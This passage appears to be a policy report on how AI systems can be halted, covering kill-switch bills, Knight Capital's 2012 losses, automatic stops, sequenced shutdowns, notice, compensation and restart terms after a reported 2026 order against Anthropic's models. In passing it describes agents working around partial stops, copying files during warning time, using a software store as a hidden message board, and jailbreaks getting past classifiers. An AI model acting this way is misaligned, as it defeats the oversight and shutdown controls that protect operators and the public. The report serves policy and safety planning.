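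Some companies are asking AI vendors for contracts that give them the right to stop the product. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, says they also need to settle how, when and at what level to use that right. Otherwise, they will be left to argue about this during an emergency.

The estimate for transmitting an order comes from ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a campaign page. It describes a hypothetical case in which a developer spots a serious problem in another company's system and has to find the right people there and persuade them to shut it down. A telephone number would help the developer reach those people, but they would still need to be persuaded.

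Detecting a loss of control may be the hardest step to speed up from outside. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) concludes that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time, and that the most reliable place to look for one is the few cloud companies that run the strongest models. Someone must then find the machines the system is running on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a shutdown as fairly straightforward while a system stays in data centres, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

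The bill before the U.S. Congress allows 15 days for an incident report, while Knight Capital ran up its losses in 45 minutes. The company may well have stopped the system itself before the report is due. But if it hasn't, the Secretary of Homeland Security could lose two weeks before starting to decide whether to order a shutdown. New York's reporting law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, or 24 in the most urgent cases. Congress could likewise ask for a short alert at once and a full report later.

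### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented example of a company failing to stop its own software comes from the stock market. The account below follows the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying those findings.

Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July 2012 it installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still had an old, unused function, and the new software reused the setting that had once switched that function on. The old function could no longer tell when an order was complete, so it would keep buying or selling indefinitely.

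When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the faulty server. Over the next 45 minutes, the router made more than 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million. Other investors suffered too, since prices moved by over 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. That limit wasn't connected to the router. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, and it fell behind as trading surged.

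Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had grown steadily, disconnecting after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. The actual loss would have depended on the prices at which Knight could unwind its trades, but a rule to disconnect before investigating would almost certainly have saved the firm a lot of money. Knight already had automatic cut-offs for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

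The market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already required such controls. Under the rule, a broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must control these systems itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Brokers still break the rule, and *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry's self-regulator, FINRA, lists missing pre-trade limits among its examiners' findings.

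European rules add an explicit kill switch. *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, which helps it find the source of a problem faster. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, describes the function as essential for managing risk and keeping markets orderly. Cancelling orders doesn't undo completed trades, so the limits that reject bad orders beforehand matter at least as much.

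Software that AI agents can't alter could enforce similar limits on them, such as how much money they spend or how many accounts they change in a minute. These limits would miss some dangers that a trading limit would catch, because one harmful email looks much like any other.

### Automatic stops and false alarms

Knight's losses grew too fast for a committee to respond, which is the usual argument for letting a machine decide on a shutdown. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that the choice should depend on the cause of the incident. If AI systems run out of control by accident, perhaps because they react to one another faster than people can follow, automatic circuit breakers should separate them and people should investigate afterwards. Stock exchanges, power grids and nuclear reactors all have such breakers.

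If an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, Gruetzemacher wants people to authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. An intelligent opponent, unlike an accident, can adapt to a fixed rule. But people may not know at first whether an incident is deliberate or accidental. Gruetzemacher accepts that the two can overlap and leaves detection to other work.

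Whether to stop first and ask questions later also depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being genuine, a genuine fault does h of damage a minute, a person needs t minutes to reach the right decision, and a needless stop costs C. An automatic stop is the better choice when

p × h × t > (1 − p) × C

If a faulty system loses $10 million a minute, roughly Knight Capital's rate, taking ten minutes to decide whether to stop it costs $100 million. If a needless stop cost $1 million, an automatic stop would be worthwhile whenever the alarm had more than about a 1% chance of being genuine. If a needless stop cost $300 million because hospitals and banks depended on the service, that chance would have to be above 75%.

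Automatic stops suit narrow measures that are easy to reverse, because even a low error rate produces many false alarms on a large service. A monitor that wrongly flags one session in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms a day on a service with a million daily sessions. An operator could accept pausing 100 sessions a day, but not shutting down the whole service that often. Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic triggers for the most drastic measures, such as cutting power or networks across whole regions, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe. The exception is a breaker with an extreme threshold, for a situation in which people could no longer act.

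The comparison is too favourable to human judgement because it leaves out the chance that the person gets the answer wrong. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff attributed a series of high-pressure alarms to a familiar nuisance. The real cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Perez also notes that people lose concentration when they watch a process that rarely requires intervention.

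Early warning can make it less necessary to choose between stopping an agent quickly and giving a person time to judge. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor flagged about 95% of an agent's violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. If monitors work this well outside the laboratory, software could pause the agent at the first warning, and a person would have time to review the case before any harm was done.

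Automatic stops can fail or be attacked. In 2017 investigators found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, and they found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Gruetzemacher recommends that a compromised circuit breaker disconnect the system by default. Many industrial plants follow the same principle, but it works only where disconnection is safe.

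### When a faster stop is more dangerous

Perez describes four "paradigms" of stopping, which differ in what makes a stop difficult.

Stopping an escalator is a simple case. It must halt at once if a rider is trapped, but for ordinary use Washington's escalators had a gentler "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest within 60 inches.

Chemical plants and refineries use a **sequenced shutdown**. A running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive materials in balance, and cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause an explosion or a toxic release. Trained operators shut the plant down in a set order, and automatic shutdown systems, relief valves and physical containment back them up. Under American law, even a court that orders people away from an imminent danger can't exclude the workers needed to shut the operation down safely. The June order against Anthropic did nearly the opposite,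 because it barred foreign members of the company's own staff from the models.

Railways are an example of a **networked stop**, in which stopping one part of a system affects the others. A train that halts between stations becomes an obstacle for the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. On modern trains, a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, so the driver can carry on to a platform where people can get out.

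That arrangement needs somebody to answer the alarm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London. The passengers pulled the alarm, which worked, but nobody told them it had. They saw little or no response and couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

A stopped train also has to stay stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes on. Firefighters dealing with a small fire in the locomotive correctly followed the railway's instructions to shut off the engine, but no one made sure that the train was in a safe state afterwards. Without the engine, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

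**The distributed stop**, which AI agents require, combines all these difficulties. Suppose one agent cancels a hospital's contract with an oxygen supplier and a second agent is about to sign up a replacement. Stopping both at that point would leave the hospital with no supplier, so the agents need an orderly shutdown, as a chemical plant does. But an agent may work around a partial stop, and a slow sequence could give it time to do more damage. The best compromise is usually to remove the agents' power to act immediately and wind down everything else in order.

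### Shutting down a hospital's AI service

Perez points out that the bill before the U.S. Congress sets no order for applying its graduated measures. Moving users to a backup comes last on its list, after shutting the system down, which would be too late for a hospital.

Imagine an AI service that sorts incoming patients by urgency, drafts treatment plans and sends medication orders to the pharmacy. Its developer discovers that it sometimes sends dangerous orders and decides to shut it down. A reasonable sequence would be:

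1. **Throttle.** The service stops taking routine cases but continues with urgent ones. Slowing every request equally would delay the patients who can least afford it.
2. **Disable tools.** The hospital revokes the password the service uses to send medication orders. It can still suggest a treatment, but a doctor has to place the order.
3. **Switch to a fallback.** Staff move to paper forms, an older version or another company's model, and check that it works before relying on it.
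4. **Stop inference.** The developer turns the model off for the hospital and preserves its records.
5. **Confirm the safe state.** Pharmacists check orders already in the queue, technicians make sure that no scheduled task is still running, and each patient has a named member of staff in charge.

If these steps took 1, 2, 20, 1 and 30 minutes, the whole shutdown would take 54 minutes, but the service would be unable to send medication orders after the first 3 minutes.

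The order must depend on what the system is doing. An AI service that balances supply and demand on a power grid might send small corrections every few seconds, so disabling its tools before a fallback had taken over could cause a blackout. In that case, the fallback should come second. But if the system were actively attacking the hospital's network, staff should cut its access immediately and accept the disruption. A developer can also cut off most of its customers at once while giving a hospital an hour to change over.

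A fallback has to be independent of whatever went wrong. Fable 5 couldn't have stood in for Mythos 5 in June, because the same order covered both. Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a minimum service without the AI system, such as sorting patients by urgency, authorising payments or supplying water. The regulator would also need its own plan, in case it relied on the system it was about to stop.

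These preparations could also speed up the decision. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown if they know the harm it causes will be manageable.

### Drills, and what to prepare in case the stop fails

ControlAI proposes a "fire drill" in which all advanced AI services shut down for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It compares this to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which operators test every hour. Ten minutes of downtime a year would be a minor inconvenience for most users, and the drill would reveal companies that couldn't carry out a shutdown order or confirm that they had.

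A five-minute shutdown of all customers at once would reveal little about how well people notice a problem and decide to act, because everyone would know the date. Five minutes is also too short to show whether a hospital could manage an outage as long as the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. And a simultaneous shutdown would be risky for services that had never tried their backups. It would be better to start by switching one customer at a time to its backup for a full working day, then hold unannounced exercises in which officials have to interpret incomplete evidence and reach the right person at the company.

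Some shutdown attempts will fail anyway. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends having other means ready, such as shutting down the servers, isolating the network or revoking the system's credentials. It also says that a system so entangled with others that nobody can safely shut it down should take no further safety-relevant actions until the entanglement is fixed. For a hospital, that restriction could amount to a shutdown, so it is much better to catch the problem when connecting the system.

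Perez adds precautions that don't depend on stopping the AI. Equipment that an agent controls, such as an oven, should have a clearly marked manual switch that anyone can use without a password. Hospitals and banks should keep offline copies of essential records that no agent can reach, and practise restoring them.

The law could also require a delay before certain actions become final. A bank might hold large transfers for an hour, or a company might keep deleted files recoverable for a week. If stopping an agent takes 45 minutes, an hour's hold leaves time to cancel a transfer it made just before the trouble began. Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. A hospital can't hold an urgent medication order for an hour, so a doctor would have to approve the order instead.

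## Who must be told, and who bears the losses?

Customers who are warned before an AI service stops usually lose less, because they have time to prepare. A hospital, for example, can switch to its backup in an orderly way only if it is warned. Customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got no warning in June 2026, and they bore the losses from the interruption themselves.

### What each party needs to know

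| Who | Before the shutdown | When it happens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers running critical services | When the service will stop, and which functions go first | What is off, and for how long | Whether they can still rely on earlier results |
| Ordinary users | Usually nothing | That the service is off, and what they can use instead | Refunds, and any errors that affect them |
| Cloud operators | Which machines or services to stop | Whether the order covers copies they resell | When they may switch them back on |
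| Other developers | Usually nothing | The flaw, in confidence, if their models may share it | The fix |
| Other governments | A warning, if their security teams use the system | Scope and general reason | The evidence, as far as secrecy allows |
| The public | Nothing | Who ordered the shutdown, and why in general terms | A fuller account |

Cloud operators are easy to forget. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models, so a customer may use a model through one of them without dealing with Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised customers to check whether a provider could keep sending requests to a suspended model unless the customer stopped it.

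The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, and Alex Sobel's British clause have nearly opposite gaps. The U.S. bill requires the company to tell operators and users only after it receives a shutdown order, so the message could arrive after the service has stopped. The message needn't include a reason, an expected duration or any advice about results the system has already produced. The bill doesn't define "operator", so it's unclear whether a cloud company reselling the model counts as one.

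UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have given Parliament the reasons for a shutdown within seven days but given customers nothing. Operators would have had a right to written reasons only if officials used the enforcement powers against them. The Secretary of State would also have had to report every six months on the causes of AI emergencies. Other developers could have learned from those reports, though perhaps months too late to fix a shared flaw.

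Neither text requires anyone to alert other developers or foreign governments. A legislature could easily combine the American duty to notify customers with the British deadline for giving reasons, and also require a confidential warning to developers whose models may have the same weakness.

### When notice does harm

Anyone who reads a notice explaining a jailbreak can learn how to use it. They can't use it on the affected model while that model is off, but other companies' models may have the same flaw and still be running. In June, the technique of asking Fable to "fix this code" soon became public. That probably did little damage, since weaker models could already do the work in the demonstration. Publicizing a technique that unlocked a model's most dangerous abilities could do much more.

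Advance warning can also help an attacker, who might use the remaining time to copy files or open another account. The attacker could be an AI agent with access to its operator's email, so it would be safer to give the warning by telephone.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations warned in advance. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, independently of the others, telling ten hospitals carries about a 10% risk and telling a hundred carries about 63%. Officials should therefore warn only the few organisations where a sudden shutdown would do the most harm.

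Customers mostly need to know what is off, for how long and whether to distrust earlier results, none of which requires describing the jailbreak. In software security, researchers similarly tell the maker about a flaw privately and usually publish the details once there is a fix. Withholding details is hardest to justify from the company that has to make the repair, yet the June letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger.

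### What customers and allies lost in June

Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption and said Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running, so most customers had a weaker substitute.

There is no good public figure for the total loss. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" from such orders, but gives no figure for June. The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but in connection with the Pentagon dispute in February, when the president also told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

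FutureSearch, a forecasting company, modelled how the restrictions affected Anthropic's value. After they ended, FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate recovered from about $627 billion to $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are forecasts of what investors might pay, so they don't measure lost sales.

Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported that Anthropic was offering partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, if they cancelled by 20 June.

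Greenberg Traurig advised business customers to look for every internal tool, sales platform or agent that might call on either model, including software that automatically adopts the newest version. Before moving work to another model, they also had to consider their promises to their own customers, restrictions on data and any rules for their industry. A regulated firm could easily have spent a large part of the 19-day outage on those checks.

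Security teams lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that an order meant to stop attackers hurt defenders. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, points out that the order sorted people by nationality rather than threat. It barred a French or British specialist protecting a power grid but not an American criminal. Neither article counts the flaws left unrepaired or the attacks that followed, so the harm to security is plausible but unmeasured.

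Fable's users still bore some losses after the models came back, because the product was slightly less useful. According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Allied governments and politicians mostly complained about dependence. Gabriel Attal, a former French prime minister, said that "the AI wars have started", and a European Commission spokesperson said the episode showed that Europe needed more technological sovereignty. Christakis, who holds a chair in AI law at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejects the idea that Washington was targeting Europe. Americans also lost access, and officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone.

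That is convincing about motive, but a European bank loses just as much if the cut-off is a side effect. Christakis also criticises the failure to consult allies or at least notify them. Calling allied cybersecurity agencies wouldn't have restored their access, but it would have given them some time to prepare.

### What the contracts cover

Developers' standard contracts leave most of the loss with the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, let the company suspend service for legal reasons or because one of its suppliers has cut it off. Anthropic accepts no liability for resulting losses, including lost data and profits. Under its consumer terms, it must try to give advance notice of a suspension, with exceptions for legal requirements and for cases such as preventing harm. A government shutdown order would probably fall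 under both exceptions.

OpenAI's business terms rule out claims for indirect and consequential damages, according to ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*. These are losses caused by a service failure, such as a bank's missed deals. The website found similar clauses on 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks, or about 83%. Its machine-written summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, adds that a customer can recover at most what it paid in the previous twelve months, and that fees are non-refundable by default.

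Suppose a firm pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $3 million of business when the model is shut down. Under terms like these, the firm could recover at most $200,000, even if it proved that the developer was at fault. If the whole loss counted as consequential, the firm would recover nothing.

A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms. Nikki Bhargava, the lawyer TechTarget interviewed, recommends using contracts to allocate liability for harm an AI system causes, because it can be very hard to prove whether the model, the data or the customer's own controls caused the harm. A shutdown clause could suspend fees during an outage, require a refund of money paid in advance and name the person the developer must call. Few small customers have the bargaining power to get such a clause.

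A liability cap in the hospital's contract with the developer generally wouldn't bind third parties, such as a patient whose treatment is delayed, because they didn't sign it. But the patient would have to show that somebody was negligent, and a developer obeying a government order would have a good defence.

### When the government must pay

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts have often refused to apply this requirement in emergencies. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied oil companies compensation for terminals in Manila that the US Army had destroyed so that advancing Japanese forces could not use them.

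An order restricting an AI model doesn't destroy it or hand it to the government. Courts usually judge restrictions on property by their economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). A developer that could use its model again after 19 days would probably lose a claim for compensation under that test, though the result might be different for a shutdown lasting years.

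Customers have an even weaker claim. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a valuable contract to buy steel plate, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output during the First World War. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the buyer's contract without taking it, and owed the buyer nothing. A hospital whose AI supplier receives a shutdown order is in much the same position as the steel buyer.

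A mistaken shutdown order may not entitle those it harms to damages. The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency's decision, lets a court cancel an unlawful order but not award money for the harm it did. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims based on policy judgements that the law leaves to officials.

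In *Fisher Bros. Sales v. United States* (1995), a federal appeals court applied that exclusion to Chilean fruit growers. US officials had reported cyanide in two grapes in 1989 and kept Chilean fruit out of the country. The growers said the laboratory work was negligent, but the court ruled that they couldn't sue. An AI company complaining that officials had misread a jailbreak report would face the same obstacle.

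Compensation claims sometimes succeed. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld compensation for turkey breeders whose healthy flock lost most of its value under a bird-flu quarantine. But the case was unusual, and a company couldn't count on the same result. The AI Kill Switch Act has no compensation clause, so these general rules would apply.

### Who should pay?

Perez argues that the law must assign responsibility when a stop fails, comes too late or is wrongful. A justified shutdown also causes losses. The developer should bear its own lost revenue, because it was selling a dangerous product, and customers should at least get back their fees for the days without service. It is harder to say who should pay for the customers' interrupted work. Making the developer pay would encourage it to build safer models but also give it a reason to resist a shutdown.

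Officials may sensibly order a shutdown on alarming evidence that later turns out to be wrong. If the public benefits from their caution, there is a good argument for spreading the cost across the public, at least for essential services. Where officials ignored evidence or singled out a company for political reasons, the government should also compensate the developer.

When the developer should have acted sooner, it should pay for the harm that an earlier shutdown would have prevented and for any extra disruption its delay caused. If it knew about a flaw for a week and told nobody, for instance, the hospital lost a week it could have used to prepare.

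### Who will hesitate?

These rules affect whether anyone stops the system. Suppose, using invented figures, that a danger would cause $500 million of harm if it were real. A shutdown would prevent that harm but cost $100 million, of which the developer would lose $20 million in revenue and customers and bystanders would lose $80 million.

| Who decides, and what they pay for | Probability of danger above which they gain by stopping |
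|---|---|
| Someone who counts every loss equally | 20% |
| Developer: its own revenue, and all the harm if it carries on | 4% |
| Developer: its own revenue, and a tenth of the harm | 40% |
| Developer: all shutdown losses, and a tenth of the harm | Never |
| Developer: all shutdown losses, and all the harm | 20% |
| Agency: all losses from false alarms, and none of the harm | Never |

A developer that pays for all the losses, whether from a shutdown or from carrying on, stops at the right point. Contract caps and the difficulty of proving causation make it unlikely that a developer will pay for them all. The fourth row shows the risk of legislation that makes a developer compensate its customers for every shutdown. If the developer will also escape most of the liability for carrying on, it has no financial reason ever to stop.

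One proposal is to give the regulator the power to order shutdowns and let companies sue over needless ones. This would take the decision away from the company, which stands to lose revenue, and the threat of a lawsuit would discourage careless orders. But as the last row shows, an agency that pays for false alarms and not for missed emergencies has a financial reason to do nothing. Officials do get blamed for disasters, which gives them a reason to act, but they can't know in advance whether they would be blamed more for a disaster or for a needless shutdown.

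It is also hard to judge afterwards whether a shutdown was "needless". If a shutdown prevents an attack, the court has no attack to examine, so a successful order can look like an overreaction. A fairer test would be whether the order was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Even then, customers and bystanders, not only the developer, would need the right to sue, because they suffer four-fifths of the loss in this example.

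Money for damages could come from general taxation instead of the agency's budget. The US Treasury already has a permanent fund that pays many court awards against the government. If their agency didn't have to pay, officials would have less reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown, but also less reason to be careful. Publishing the reasons for each order and having it independently reviewed could restore some of the incentive to be careful.

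### What farmers are paid for

Governments have dealt with a similar incentive problem in controlling animal disease. A farmer who reports a sick bird may lose the whole flock, so without compensation the farmer might keep quiet while the disease spreads.

The US Animal Health Protection Act requires the Secretary of Agriculture to compensate owners for animals the Secretary orders destroyed. The payment is based on fair market value, minus any compensation from other sources. Owners get nothing for animals that caught the disease because the owner broke disease-control rules. Under the Department of Agriculture's bird flu regulations, larger poultry farms can be paid only if they also have a plan to keep infection out. When a company owns the birds and a farmer raises them under contract, the two can share the payment.

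Britain's Animal Health Act 1981 gives farmers a stronger incentive to report bird flu early. The government pays for healthy birds that it kills but not for diseased ones, so a farmer who reports the first few cases can be paid for most of the flock, while one who waits may have few birds left to claim for.

An AI scheme could adopt these conditions. A developer might face lower fines only if it had reported the flaw promptly and followed its own safety plan. Customers running essential services might receive compensation only if they had kept a working fallback.

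The payments are harder to copy. Compensation for a slaughtered hen can be based on its market price, but a suspended model still exists, and the loss comes from the time it is switched off. The closest equivalent is the income a farm loses while its sheds stand empty, which livestock schemes generally don't cover. Disease also often reaches careful farms from outside, whereas a model's flaws usually come from the company that built it. Full compensation could reward a developer for releasing a model too early, and would send public money to some of the world's most valuable companies.

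It would make more sense to compensate the hospitals and utilities that depend on the model. A fund, paid for by a levy on large developers, could cover their extra staff and other costs of running without it. Developers would pay the levy whether or not a shutdown happened, so a single order would add little to their costs and they would have less reason to fight it.

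## What must hold before a stopped system is restarted?

The losses from a shutdown keep growing until somebody lets the system run again. A restart rule has to settle several things that a shutdown order can leave open:

- Who decides?
- Must officials show that the danger remains, or must the developer show that it has gone?
- What counts as a repair?
- Who tests it?
- Does the system return all at once or in stages?
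- What does somebody watch afterwards, and for how long?
- What happens if nobody decides?

Whatever the rule says about proof, the developer has to prove that a system is safe if it stays off until an official acts, and the official has to prove that it is still dangerous if it restarts unless an official acts. Most bills and laws don't address these points, which also makes it harder to justify a stop.

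A shutdown can achieve nothing if "repair" is poorly defined. In July 2026 OpenAI rebuilt the software store that its test agents had crashed, but did not address the agents' use of it as a message board. The agents soon had a new message board, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed.

### The terms on which Fable 5 and Mythos 5 returned

In June, Anthropic had little guidance on what it had to do to get US restrictions lifted, because the government's descriptions were too vague for engineers to test a model against. Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that US officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote on X that the government had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove reported.

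Public knowledge of the final terms comes mainly from Lutnick's letter of 30 June and Anthropic's announcement the same day, which don't list the same things. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports three commitments from the letter: Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The New York Times reporters Frenkel and Swanson say Lutnick also wrote that the company had taken steps to address the models' risks, but the passages they quote don't name the new classifier.

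| Term | Where it appears | Condition or offer? |
|---|---|---|
| The three commitments | Lutnick's letter | Condition, since a breach could bring the controls back |
| A classifier that blocks the reported technique | Anthropic's announcement | Probably a condition in practice |
| More harmless requests blocked | Anthropic's announcement | Neither; a side effect of the classifier |
| Testing by the Commerce Department's own researchers | Anthropic's announcement | Unclear whether Anthropic had to pass |
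| Mythos 5 back first, for approved organisations | Lutnick's letter of 26 June | Imposed by the government |
| Early access for government testers | Anthropic's announcement | Offered, though it may be how Anthropic keeps its promise on protocols |
| Staff and computing power for joint research; a shared industry standard | Anthropic's announcement | Offered |

Anthropic describes the offers as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. The letter also gives no criteria for reimposing the controls and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Axios reported that Lutnick could also change the list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 "at any time".

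Perez describes the return more favourably, as a structured reopening, done in sequence and conditional on evidence, which current AI laws almost entirely neglect. That fairly describes how it ended, but officials worked out the sequence as they went along, and most of the evidence stayed private. Earlier in June, officials had reportedly told the department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The public therefore has only Anthropic's account of CAISI's favourable verdict on Fable's safeguards.

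### Was blocking one technique enough?

The new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make the remaining failures tolerable.

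The government's original worry extended beyond one jailbreak technique. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too. An adversary could use a different jailbreak just as well. Computer Weekly reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got past the safeguards of every system it tested, although the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

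The repair, a new classifier, fits neither side's account of the danger very well. If Anthropic is right that the technique unlocked only routine defensive work, the classifier made Fable little safer. If the government was right that attackers could turn Fable into a weapon, the classifier blocked one way of doing so but left others to be found.

A test of the safeguards as a whole could resolve the wider worry, and CAISI apparently ran one. But Anthropic says the researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, this suggests that Fable could have passed such a test on the day of the order, and that the main changes by 30 June were in what officials knew and what Anthropic had promised.

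Zvi Mowshowitz proposed testing a jailbroken Fable and weaker models on flaws that only Mythos had been able to find and exploit. That would have been a better restart test, because the result could have gone against either side.

The repair also made the product somewhat worse. Anthropic's list of what Fable's classifiers are meant to allow includes debugging and fixing simple flaws in code, but the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during that work. Officials who approve a restart will be blamed if an attack follows, but very little if a programmer's request is refused, so repairs will tend to be over-cautious if they are judged only by the danger they remove. Spencer Fane advises customers to settle in their contracts whether such a change counts as a material change in the service.

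### How markets, aircraft, plants and robotaxis restart

Older industries have had to answer the same questions. The table draws on US stock exchange rules, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) orders, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) process-safety standard, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

| | Stock-market halt | Boeing 737 MAX | Pre-startup review | Cruise | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
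|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Nobody; the rule is automatic | The FAA, for the United States | The plant's owner | The state's motor vehicle department | The Commerce Secretary |
| What somebody must show | Nothing | Listed changes to each aircraft | Equipment, procedures, hazard checks and training are in order | Completion of steps set by the department | That the government's concerns are resolved |
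| How it returns | All at once, by auction | Aircraft by aircraft | Usually one unit at a time | Driverless service never returned in California | Approved organisations, then everyone |
| If nobody decides | Trading resumes | It stays grounded | It stays off | It stays suspended | The restrictions stay |
| Length of the stop | 15 minutes | 20 months | No set length | Permanent, in effect | 18 days |

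Stock markets have the simplest rule. Trading in all American shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies late in the afternoon. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020.

When trading resumes after a 15-minute stock-market halt, nobody has to show that the cause of the fall has gone. The halt is meant to give people time to think, everyone can see the index, and a further fall to the next threshold would stop trading again. A similar automatic restart could suit an AI agent that a monitor has paused for unusually rapid activity. It would not help against a jailbreak, because the same jailbreak would still work after the pause.

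The 737 MAX had to be repaired before it could fly again. In its two crashes, which killed 346 people, a false reading from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019 with no end date. It lifted the order in November 2020 and issued a directive listing what airlines had to do to each aircraft before returning it to service. They had to install software that compared two sensors and limited how far it could move the controls. They also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight, and pilots needed new training.

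The FAA could test all this because investigators had identified the mechanism that caused the crashes. Engineers could feed the new software the same false reading and see how it responded. Every aircraft also had a serial number and a known operator. The FAA's approval covered only the United States, so Europe's regulator decided separately in January 2021 and China's in December 2021. The approval also covered only the faults that the review had looked for. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because bolts were missing, a fault unrelated to the software.

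OSHA requires a **pre-startup safety review** before dangerous chemicals enter a new hazardous plant or one that has been significantly modified. The owner must confirm that the equipment matches its design, that procedures are adequate, that the hazards of any change have been assessed, and that the operators have finished their training. The check works because an inspector can compare the equipment with its design, such as a valve with a drawing. Its weakness is that the owner decides whether to restart, without needing an official's approval. BP's own rules required a review before it restarted a unit at its Texas City refinery in March 2005, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had done one. The unit exploded during the restart and killed 15 workers.

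**Cruise** is the closest of these cases to a modern AI system. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Three weeks later California suspended the company's driverless permits indefinitely and gave it a list of steps towards getting them back. The state called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise disputed the state's claim that it had at first shown officials only part of the video of the crash.

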